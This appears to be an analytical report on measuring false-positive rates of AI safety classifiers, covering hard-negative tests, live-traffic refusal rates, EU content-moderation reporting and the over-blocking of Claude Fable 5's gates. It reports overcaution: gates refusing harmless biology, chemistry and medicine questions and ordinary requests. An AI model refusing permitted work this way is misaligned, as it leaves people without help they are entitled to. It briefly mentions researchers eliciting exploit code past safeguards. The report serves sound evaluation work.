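Something similar happened with long prompts in the Gemini study. One attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily, flagged none of the 812 very long clean prompts, but it also missed 88% of the very long attacks. Adding long prompts to its training data raised its FPR on them to 1.17% and cut its misses to 1.3%. Testers can avoid misreading a low FPR by including a few obviously dangerous inputs of each kind. If the classifier also fails to flag those, its low FPR on that kind is no evidence that it can recognise harmless inputs.

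### Changing one feature at a time

Datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so a tester can learn more about what causes false positives by altering the same inputs in several ways. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with 218 harmless image-question pairs. They made three harmless versions of each pair: one in which the text fitted the image loosely, one with alarming words, and one that asked the model to play a role.

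| Detector | Loose fit between image and text | Alarming words | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 3.67% | 18.35% | 6.88% |
| HiddenDetect-7B | 5.05% | 44.50% | 11.47% |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 4.59% | 54.13% | 8.72% |
| JailDAM | 30.27% | 81.65% | 33.95% |

Alarming words caused the most false positives for all four detectors. JailDAM compares inputs with a stored list of unsafe concepts, which probably explains why it flagged 178 of the 218 pairs with such words. Because each column uses versions of the same pairs, differences in the underlying questions can't explain the pattern.

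In another test, Jing and colleagues made harmless inputs longer, added instruction templates or required several steps of reasoning. SelfGuard flagged 20.18% of these inputs, slightly more than the 18.35% it flagged among harmless inputs with alarming words. SelfGuard learns what harmless inputs normally look like and flags departures from that pattern, so it is prone to flagging harmless inputs that are unusual. A control set containing only harmless inputs with alarming words would miss this weakness.

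### A threshold from one corpus applied to another

In the examples so far, harmless inputs that resemble attacks usually produced more flags than ordinary ones. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured this difference for detectors that score whole conversations. Their benchmark contains generated conversations with eight user messages each. Each conversation that gradually becomes dangerous has a harmless "twin" on a similar topic.

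The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in the benchmark's validation set. They then applied the same thresholds to the benchmark's 120 harmless test conversations and to conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users shared online. Their protocol calls for at least 1,000 ShareGPT conversations.

| Detector | Harmless twins flagged | ShareGPT conversations flagged |
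|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three warning signs | 72.5% | 0% |
| CRA-Net | 42.5% | 20% |
| CRA-Net DA | 17.5% | 0% |

(CRA-Net is a small neural network that follows the same warning signs over the conversation. CRA-Net DA has extra training that discourages it from relying on features of one type of attack.)

All three detectors flagged many more twins than ShareGPT conversations, so the false-positive rate on the twins, the chosen control set, greatly overstated the rate on ShareGPT. Two of the detectors also ranked in the opposite order on the two sets, because CRA-Net flagged fewer twins than the weighted sum did but many more ShareGPT conversations.

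For the 0% results, the upper bound on the FPR is 0.3% if each detector scored 1,000 independent conversations. But Mishra and colleagues removed conversations with unsafe keywords from the ShareGPT sample. This excluded some dangerous conversations, along with harmless ones about crime, medicine or security that a detector is more likely to flag by mistake. The FPR on all harmless ShareGPT conversations could therefore be higher.

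The twins also have an artefact. In one type of attack, the user collects personal details about a fictional target, while the harmless twins ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The name-detection software often found more names in the harmless conversations, so the weighted sum tended to score these twins higher than the attacks (AUROC 0.336, where chance is 0.5). Some of its false positives therefore come from how the researchers built the twins, and may be a poor guide to real conversations.

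### Languages and dialects

Published comparisons across languages often omit the false-positive rate. *PGuard* gives results on PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages, as F1 scores. F1 combines missed attacks and false positives into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

On a test with 100 dangerous and 100 clean prompts, a classifier that catches 90 dangerous prompts and flags 30 clean ones has an F1 of 0.82 and an FPR of 30%. A classifier that catches 70 and flags one clean prompt has the same F1 but an FPR of 1%. WildGuard's F1 was 0.869 on one of the general text benchmarks and 0.726 on PolyGuardPrompts, but the drop could come from more missed attacks, more false positives or both.

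Chen's test of COGNIT-Guard gives false-positive rates in Chinese, but only for legal and compliance questions, so it can't show whether the language itself affects the rate. A better test would translate the same clean prompts into several languages, have native speakers check that the translations are still harmless, and compare the classifier's flags for each prompt across languages.

Research on older toxicity classifiers suggests that dialect can also affect false-positive rates. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels in those datasets had a similar bias. If the people who label a control set consider a dialect offensive, they will remove harmless inputs in that dialect from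 the clean set, and the measured FPR will not include the classifier's errors on those inputs.

### Errors in both directions

The false-positive rate on hard negatives will usually overstate the rate in use when such inputs are rare and the classifier handles the rest well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a rate of 14.09% on short hard negatives but 0.39% on a mix where they make up 1% of prompts. Labelling mistakes and artefacts such as the historical names can raise the measured rate further.

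The same kind of test understates the FPR when users often send harmless prompts that the classifier flags more often than the test prompts. If half of a product's clean requests were like the very long prompts in the Gemini study, the MultiMax probe would have an FPR of at least 41%, although it flagged only 6.04% of short hard negatives. Public benchmarks can also become too easy. A classifier trained on XSTest's safe prompts, or on new prompts of the same ten types, will probably have a low FPR on XSTest without improving as much on other inputs.

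The hard-negative rate alone therefore cannot show the direction of the error. The size of the error also differs between classifiers. Flash's rate on hard negatives was 56 times its rate on short ordinary prompts, but the MultiMax probe's was only about 5 times as high.

### What hard negatives are good for

Hard negatives produce many more false positives per input than ordinary prompts. At Flash's rates, a tester should expect about 35 false positives from 250 short hard negatives but fewer than one from 250 ordinary prompts. A developer who wants to know why a classifier makes these mistakes can therefore use hard negatives to collect examples with far fewer inputs.

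Contrasting prompts can also reveal reliance on trigger words. In Zhang and colleagues' test, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful prompts, but it also blocked 78 of the 100 hard benign ones. On inputs of this kind, it was mostly responding to something that the harmful and harmless prompts have in common. A test with only harmful and ordinary prompts would have shown a much wider gap, with 100 blocked against 13.

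A fixed set of hard negatives is especially useful for comparing two versions of the same classifier. Both versions score the same prompts, so the tester can ignore those on which they agree. Suppose a new version flags eight of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one flagged. If the versions were equally prone to error, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The split therefore suggests that the update made the classifier worse on such inputs, even though only nine verdicts changed.

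The developer can then look at the eight prompts, find the cause and retrain the classifier. After that, the developer can still use the set to check whether the same mistake has returned, but needs new hard negatives to estimate the false-positive rate on prompts of this kind.

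## Rates measured on live traffic

Live traffic contains each kind of input in its true proportion, so a developer that tests a classifier on it does not need to estimate how much weight to give each kind. Since January 2025, Anthropic has published several refusal rates measured this way. They are closer to what users experience than a rate on hard negatives, but they count every refusal, including correct ones.

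### 5,000 Claude.ai conversations

Sharma and colleagues drew 5,000 conversations at random from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone with the same model behind two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, both using a constitution about chemical weapons. The classifiers increased the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

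In 5,000 conversations, 0.38 points is a net 19 extra refusals. If 19 were a simple count, the exact two-sided 95% interval would run from about 0.23% to 0.59%. But it is the difference between two counts. Let b be the number of conversations that got a refusal only with the classifiers, and c the number that got one only without them. With n conversations, the increase and its approximate standard error are

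increase = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A classifier can't turn a refusal into an answer, so c is 0 if both systems start from the same answer. But language models choose their words partly at random. If the test generated a new answer for each system, the model may have refused a borderline request once and answered it the other time. The same net increase of 19 then becomes less certain:

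| Refused only with classifiers (b) | Refused only without (c) | Approximate 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0.21 to 0.55 points |
| 29 | 10 | 0.14 to 0.62 points |
| 69 | 50 | −0.05 to 0.81 points |

The data in the last row are compatible with no increase. When c = 0, the formula reduces to the standard error of a single proportion, which Sharma and colleagues used for their error bars.

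The comparison also leaves out flags on requests that Claude would have refused anyway, because those flags don't add to the increase in refusals. The classifiers may therefore have flagged more than 0.38% of the conversations.

The sample was a fair test in one important respect, since the developers had not tuned the gate on it. The harmless examples in the training data came from contractors rather than users, and the thresholds came from two public datasets, WildChat and OR-Bench. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within three limits:

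- an increase of at most 0.5 points on WildChat conversations with several turns
- a rate of at most 5% on single WildChat requests
- an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench

The limits differ tenfold, so they would have been a poor guide to the rate on Claude.ai.

An earlier prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Its developers had prioritized robustness against attacks, and its constitution covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then added many more permitted topics to the constitution, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training data more. After these changes, a gate for the same four kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38-point increase was measured using the improved method with a narrower constitution about chemical weapons, so part of the difference between that figure and 44% may reflect the policy's narrower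 scope.

### The same rate on WildChat, different rates in production

Cunningham and colleagues report production refusal rates for four systems, all covering the same four kinds of weapons. The last-generation system scores requests and answers separately. The exchange classifier scores each answer together with its request. In the two-stage cascade, a small exchange classifier selects which exchanges a larger one checks. The production-grade system replaces the small classifier with a probe.

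| System | Refusal rate on production traffic | Equivalent to one refusal in |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 1,370 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2,630 queries |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 2,780 queries |
| Production grade | 0.050% | 2,000 queries |

The researchers set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. In production, one refused almost twice as many queries as the other. Two systems with equal refusal rates on a public dataset can therefore have quite different rates on a company's own traffic. Some of the difference may have arisen because the two systems guarded different Claude models and may have run in different weeks.

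Setting a threshold this way also leaves the WildChat rate uncertain. If a developer uses 10,000 conversations, only ten lie above the threshold, so the rate on new WildChat conversations could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things, so the nearly eightfold difference doesn't show how much the rate improved. The 0.38% is an increase over the model's own refusals and counts conversations, while the 0.05% is a total for the gate and counts queries. If a conversation has five queries and at most one is refused, 0.38% of conversations is 0.076% of queries. The refusal rates in the table are a better basis for comparison. They fell by about a third from the last generation to the production-grade system, which refuses more queries than the two-stage cascade. The production-grade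 system's main advantages are that it needs much less computation and resists attacks better.

The paper is also inconsistent about when the 0.05% was measured. The main text attributes it to a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, but according to a figure caption in the appendix, the production refusal rates come from the first week after deployment. Users never see the gate's decisions in a shadow deployment, whereas after a real deployment they can reword a refused question or give up. The December traffic may also include fewer questions from laboratories and universities than usual because of the holidays.

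Sampling error is probably a small part of the uncertainty. To measure a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, a developer needs about 770,000 independent queries, which a popular product receives quickly. Queries from the same user are related, so the developer actually needs more, but this is still feasible.

### From flag rate to false-positive rate

The 0.05% is a flag rate, so it includes correct refusals, such as a blocked request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Solving the flag-rate equation for the FPR gives

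FPR = (flag rate − π × TPR) / (1 − π)

where π is again the dangerous share of the traffic. The TPR must lie between 0 and 1, and putting in these two extremes gives a range for the FPR that requires no knowledge of how well the gate catches attacks:

(flag rate − π) / (1 − π) ≤ FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − π)

If the lower limit comes out negative, it is simply 0. For a flag rate of 0.05%, the range is:

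| Dangerous share of traffic (π) | Lowest possible FPR | Highest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.049% | 0.050% |
| 0.01% | 0.040% | 0.050% |
| 0.04% | 0.010% | 0.050% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.051% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.056% |

The upper limit on the FPR barely depends on π, the share of queries that are dangerous. Even if π were 10%, the FPR on that traffic could not exceed 0.056%. To support a bound of 0.05% with a control set, a tester would need to draw about 6,000 harmless inputs at random from the same traffic and find that the classifier flagged none of them.

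The lower limit on the false-positive rate is useful when a classifier flags a large share of traffic. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic must have been wrong in nearly all of its refusals. Even if 1% of conversations were dangerous and it caught them all, it still refused 43% of the harmless ones.

To find where in the range the FPR lies, a developer only has to review flagged queries. Let v be the share of flagged queries that reviewers judge clean. Out of N queries, the gate has then flagged N × flag rate × v clean ones, and the traffic contains N × (1 − π) clean queries in total. Dividing the first by the second gives

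FPR = flag rate × v / (1 − π)

Suppose a classifier flags 500 of a million queries. Reviewers read 200 of the 500, chosen at random, and find that 150 are harmless. Then v, the share of flagged queries that are harmless, is about 75%, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is about 0.0375%. The 95% interval for v runs from about 68% to 81%, so the FPR on those million queries is between roughly 0.034% and 0.040%. Reviewers would have to read about 400,000 queries chosen at random from all traffic to find the same number of false positives.

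They also don't need a good estimate of π. In this example, the dangerous queries the gate caught make up 0.0125% of the traffic. Even if the gate caught only one in ten, π would be 0.125%, and the FPR after dividing by 1 − π would still round to 0.0375%.

The estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement. If they mistake one in ten of the harmless flagged queries for dangerous ones, the estimated FPR is a tenth too low.

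### Harmless refusals in system cards

System cards, the reports on a model's tests that developers publish at release, often cover over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). However, these results usually describe the model's own behaviour on test prompts, not a gate's behaviour on live traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics in Anthropic's standard safety tests. Fable 5.1 has the same weights but adds gates for biology and cybersecurity, and the result doesn't include refusals by those gates. The tests also used a control set rather than live traffic.

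According to the card, Fable 5.1's gates produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic defines false positives here as blocked uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", so blocks inside the safety margin don't count. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity gates, so a lower false-positive rate does not by itself mean that harmless requests get through more often.

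The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a similar gap. In it, Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the model's answers to chosen prompts and the second is about separate classifiers on real sessions.

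Over-refusal also varies with the topic of the test. On cybersecurity test cases for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 over-refused more often than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused malicious requests much more reliably. A security engineer would learn more from that comparison than from a low over-refusal rate on questions about wellbeing. But the test cases are still a selection, so they don't measure how often the model over-refuses engineers who use the product.

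### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Social media companies have used automated moderation for much longer than AI companies have used gates, and EU law requires them to report how well it works. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required online services to publish moderation reports at least once a year. Very large platforms and search engines must report twice a year. According to the European Commission, the reports should include "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated systems. The first reports in a harmonised format were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

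Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the requirement does not specify a dataset or who decides the correct answers. Taken literally, accuracy is the number of correct decisions divided by all decisions, which is a poor measure when few posts break the rules. If one post in a thousand does, a system that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate. Wei and colleagues conclude that without further specification, the law allows deficient reporting.

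Many different figures could be called a platform's error rate. Suppose that users publish a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. The automated system removes 8,000 of these and also removes 2,000 harmless posts. Users appeal one in ten of the harmless posts' removals and one in twenty of the other removals. Of these 600 appeals, the platform correctly grants the 200 that involve harmless posts.

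| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all posts | 4,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| False-positive rate | 2,000 / 990,000 | 0.2% |
| Harmless posts among removals | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| Reversals among removals | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |
| Reversals among appeals | 200 / 600 | 33% |

All five figures describe the same system in the same period, so a platform that wanted to look accurate could report 0.2% and a critic could quote 33%.

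Appeals are a convenient source of data because users and appeal reviewers have already done the labelling. But users decide whether to appeal, so the appealed removals are not a random sample of all removals. Someone who depends on a post for income will probably appeal more often than someone who made a joke. In the example, only one in ten wrongful removals reaches a reviewer, so 2% of removals are reversed when 20% were wrong. If the platform made appeals easier and users appealed three in ten wrongful removals, the share reversed would rise to 6% without any change in the classifier.

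The share of appeals that succeed can overstate or understate how often the classifier's flags are wrong. Users who know they broke the rules may appeal anyway, which lowers the share, or only users with a strong case may appeal, which raises it. Any measure based on appeals also depends on the reviewers. If they mistake a dialect or a joke for a violation, as the classifier did, they will uphold its error.

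DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a report that Facebook commissioned from independent experts in 2019, years before the DSA. The experts wanted Facebook to publish precision and recall (another name for the TPR) for both human and automated decisions. They also wanted it to publish reversal rates, but warned against using these as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

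An AI company that counted complaints about its gate would have the same problem, because many users will reword a blocked question or take it to another model without complaining. A random sample of flagged queries avoids this bias because the developer, not the user, decides which ones a reviewer sees.

### Specialists hidden in the average

A correct false-positive rate for all of a product's traffic puts only a weak limit on the rate for a small group of users, such as one profession. If a classifier flags 0.05% of all queries, a group that sends a share w of them can have a flag rate of up to 0.05% / w. That limit is 5% for a group that sends 1% of the queries and 50% for one that sends 0.1%.

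Both Anthropic studies found signs that false-positive rates vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry-related queries than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged a larger share of benign scientific requests than two separate classifiers did, even though all three were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

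Rates of fallbacks and refusals for Fable 5 varied widely between benchmark tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Developers can reduce this problem by publishing separate rates by topic, language and type of customer, but measuring the rates for small groups takes more data. A group that makes up 0.1% of a million queries has only 1,000, so even if none are flagged, the 95% upper bound on its flag rate is 0.3%, six times the average of 0.05%.

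### Users change what they send

The published production rates also describe only one company's users. The 5,000 conversations came from free and Pro accounts on a chat service, and businesses that build Claude into their own software may send very different requests. The exchange classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT, but 0.038% of production traffic. Another company using the same classifier could see a different rate from either of these.

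A gate can also change the traffic that the developer uses to measure it. Suppose users send 100,000 clean requests a week and a gate flags 200 of them, or 0.2%. Some users learn which questions fail and stop asking them, which removes 150 of the 200 flagged requests. The gate now flags 50 of 99,850 clean requests, or 0.05%. Its measured FPR has fallen by three-quarters, although the gate is the same and users get no more answers.

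Users who retry have the opposite effect. If they resend each of the 200 flagged requests twice in slightly different words, and the gate flags every attempt, it flags 600 of 100,400 requests, or 0.6%. The number of unanswered questions is still 200.

A shadow deployment avoids both effects unless another gate already blocks similar requests, in which case users have already adapted their requests to that gate. In the first week after a real deployment, few users have had time to change their habits, but the traffic may include many repeated attempts.

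Special access can lower the average too. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for its Mythos models, which have more permissive safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the company recently expanded the programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. If biologists who often triggered Fable's gates move to Mythos, the flag rate on Fable falls. Those biologists are better off, but a biologist who stays on Fable gets the same false positives as before.

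## The Claude Fable 5 classifiers after release

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and published a forecast of how often its safety classifiers would trigger. Within two days, the technology press was reporting complaints that they triggered on harmless requests. Outsiders then tested the classifiers on exam questions and benchmarks, and Anthropic revised the classifiers several times over the summer.

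### The forecast and its unit

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API, the interface for building Fable into other software, got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

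In its launch post, Anthropic forecast that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and reported that more than 95% of sessions in its early data had no fallback. These figures describe the flag rate per session, which is different from the false-positive rate per request.

The figure appeared on launch day, so it must come from sessions before general release. Anthropic did not say whose sessions they were. The early testers it named included the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, whose staff probably ask few questions about biology. If most of the sessions came from companies like these, the rate among the general public could have been higher.

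The same post also warned that, for the time being, Fable would fall back on "most requests related to biology and chemistry".

### Two smaller figures

Two much lower percentages also circulated after the launch. One, 0.03%, is sometimes quoted as a share of developers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces it to Anthropic's system card, where the wording is "~0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". The figure covers only a fourth safeguard, which targets requests for help building frontier language models, so it does not measure how often the biology or cybersecurity classifiers triggered.

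The rate could be high for a few customers even though the average is small. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. Organisations that build language models probably send more traffic than average, which would make the share lower.

The other figure is that 0.05% of queries fall back to Opus 4.8. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, a rewrite of a Fast Company article, attributes it to Anthropic. The launch post doesn't include this figure, and the two are hard to reconcile. If more than half of biology and chemistry requests fell back, and fallbacks were only 0.05% of all queries, biology and chemistry would make up less than 0.1% of queries. That seems too low for an assistant that people consult about their symptoms and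 homework. The figure matches the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an earlier gate on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so someone may have confused the two systems. Without a better source, it should not be used for Fable.

### What users reported

On 10 June, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Developments Today lists examples including RNA sequencing data from sheep, résumé edits and shopping lists, and one user complained that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger the biology gate. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release very exciting but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

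Much of the anger in the first days was about the safeguard against frontier AI development, which originally gave users deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic apologised and changed it to a visible fallback, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Its explanation, which Developments Today repeats, is that people can probe a visible safeguard and work around it, so it has to cover a wider range of requests than a hidden one. On this account, the change that critics asked for made harmless requests more likely to trigger the safeguard.

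If the reports are accurate, Fable's classifiers flagged some harmless requests. The classifiers check files, memory and search results as well as the user's message, so a developer investigating a flag on "hello" should look there for the cause. The classifier may have reacted to a project file that the user had forgotten about.

The reports can't give a rate, because they have no denominator. The number of public complaints is the product of three quantities:

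complaints = users × share wrongly flagged × share of those who complain in public

The number of complaints alone doesn't show what share of users had a false flag. Suppose 1,000 people complain. If the product has 20 million users and one in ten affected users complains, 10,000 people, or 0.05% of users, had a false flag. If it has a million users and only one in a hundred affected users complains, 100,000 people had one, or 10% of users, which is 200 times the first rate.

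Complaints, like appeals against moderation decisions, are a biased sample of the errors. Reports of no trouble have the same weakness. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions hitting the classifiers only when asking Fable about its own system card, but this is the experience of one user with particular interests.

### An unofficial test on exam questions

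*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a write-up with no connection to Anthropic, reports a small test in which the number of questions is known, so a block rate can be calculated. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, for a total of 120. They sent each question to Fable 5 once, in a separate session of the coding tool Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script counted a block if the tool returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy.

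| Subject | Blocked | Block rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 82% or more |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | up to 18% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | up to 18% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | up to 18% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | up to 18% |

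(The last column gives exact 95% limits, one-sided for 0 and 15 blocks and two-sided otherwise, assuming independent questions.)

The blocked questions were plainly harmless. One was about natural selection in a population of giraffes, another about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a three-component mixture, and another about how long muscles take to restore phosphocreatine after intense exercise. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions through the same tool, so neither the software nor the wording of the instruction explains the blocks.

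The write-up's headline false-positive rate, 36% (43 of 120 questions), depends on the mix of subjects that the testers chose. All 43 blocks fell on the four subjects in biology, chemistry and medicine, which supplied half of the questions. The gate blocked 72% of the questions in those subjects (43 of 60). If such questions made up 2% of a product's traffic and the gate blocked nothing else, the overall rate would be 1.4%, and if they made up 10%, it would be 7.2%. The test does not measure their actual share of traffic. Real requests also differ from exam questions in length and form.

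The gate blocked none of the 15 mathematics questions, but it could still block up to 18% of mathematics questions of this kind. Pooling mathematics, philosophy and econometrics gives no blocks in 45 questions and an upper bound of 6.4%, which applies only to an equal mix of the three subjects. The testers took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random 15, so both bounds depend on the early questions being typical of the rest.

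The test is informative about differences between subjects. If the gate treated high-school biology and mathematics alike, a split of 15 blocks to none would occur by chance about once in 78 million tests. The gate clearly reacted to the subject or to something associated with it, such as biological vocabulary.

The testers also stress that the gate blocked high-school biology more often than virology, a subject it was presumably meant to cover, but the evidence for this is much weaker. If both subjects had the same block rate, a gap of at least four questions in either direction would arise about 10% of the time. The data do support the claim that the gate failed to let high-school biology through while it was blocking most of the virology.

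The zero for computer security also needs careful interpretation, because Fable refused nearly all of Vals AI's cybersecurity questions. An exam question about a security concept and a request to carry out a security task can both count as "cybersecurity", but the gate may treat them very differently. The testers suggest that it targets code and operations rather than concepts. A stratum defined only by subject can therefore be too coarse.

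According to the write-up, which is undated, Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time. The high block rate for elementary biology is consistent with the version that Anthropic ran before revising the classifier in August.

### A low average and a near-total block

Professional evaluators got equally scattered results in June. The figures for outside benchmarks below come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, except those for the exam questions:

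| Inputs | Unit | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | tasks | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | tasks | about 35% |
| Unofficial MMLU test | questions | 36% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity | questions | nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because they are based on different units and different mixes of subjects. Advanced science makes up far more of the benchmarks than of ordinary use.

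Vals AI scored Fable twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the company's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. This drop is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable refused at least 37.6% of GPQA Diamond.

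The forecast of under 5% also doesn't show how concentrated the fallbacks are. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable with "almost all biology queries blocked". The forecast and this statement can both be true if few sessions touch on biology. Suppose 4% of sessions include a biology or chemistry question and the gate flags all of these, along with 0.5% of the other sessions. The overall rate would then be about 4.5%, or one fallback in 22 sessions, but a biology teacher would have one in nearly every lesson plan.

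The two statements together also imply that, if nearly every session with a biology question had a fallback, such sessions can't have been much more than 5% of the total in the early data. A company whose staff ask about biology all day therefore couldn't use the published average to estimate how often its own sessions would have a fallback.

### Revisions from June to September

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Anthropic restored access the next day.

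Anthropic published a figure for the benefit of this change but none for its effect on harmless requests. By the company's own account, the benefit was modest, because every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. A programmer whose debugging session fell back to Opus 4.8 in July was inconvenienced by a safeguard against a technique that had exposed no unique capability.

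Anthropic updated Fable's biology safeguards on 7 August and reported that, in its testing, the change "reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across our product surfaces". Users could expect far fewer fallbacks for questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Dual-use requests still fell back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also reported a cut of about 85% in biology blocks, with virology and toxicology still barred.

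A cut of 85% is a relative change, so the remaining rate depends on the starting rate. The August wording applies the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, including correct ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, makes the narrower claim that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions".

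Suppose the launch gate flagged 9,500 of every 10,000 biology queries, including every dual-use one, and the revised gate still flags every dual-use query. The false-positive rate on the remaining, clean biology queries would then be:

| Dual-use queries per 10,000 | If all biology fallbacks fell by 85% | If flags on clean queries fell by 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 500 | 9.7% | 14.2% |
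| 1,000 | 4.7% | 14.2% |

With 1,000 dual-use queries, the first reading leaves 1,425 flags, of which 1,000 are correct and 425 are on the 9,000 clean queries. The second reading leaves three times as many. Under either reading, the revised gate would flag harmless biology questions far more often than you would expect for requests in general from the session average.

Outsiders could easily check the improvement, because the unofficial exam test comes with its questions and scripts. If the 85% reduction applied equally to high-school biology, the classifiers should block about two of 15 questions in a new run instead of all 15.

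Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the release as a response to customers' concerns. Anthropic claims in one part of its announcement that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", and in another that Claude Code users have around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different quantities, because Anthropic also changed the policy. Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, which the old rules restricted, but it still may not write exploits for them.

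Suppose the old gate intervened 100 times, and 30 of these were correct flags on requests to find vulnerabilities. Allowing such requests removes those 30. To reach 40 interventions, the new gate has to drop only 30 of the other 70, a cut of 43%. Users get 60 fewer interventions, but only part of that reduction comes from the classifier making fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's baseline for Fable 5.1 is "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably include the stricter classifier from June. If that classifier had doubled the number of interventions, a 60% cut would leave them only 20% below their level at launch. The summary of the Fable 5.1 system card gives no figure for the change since launch.

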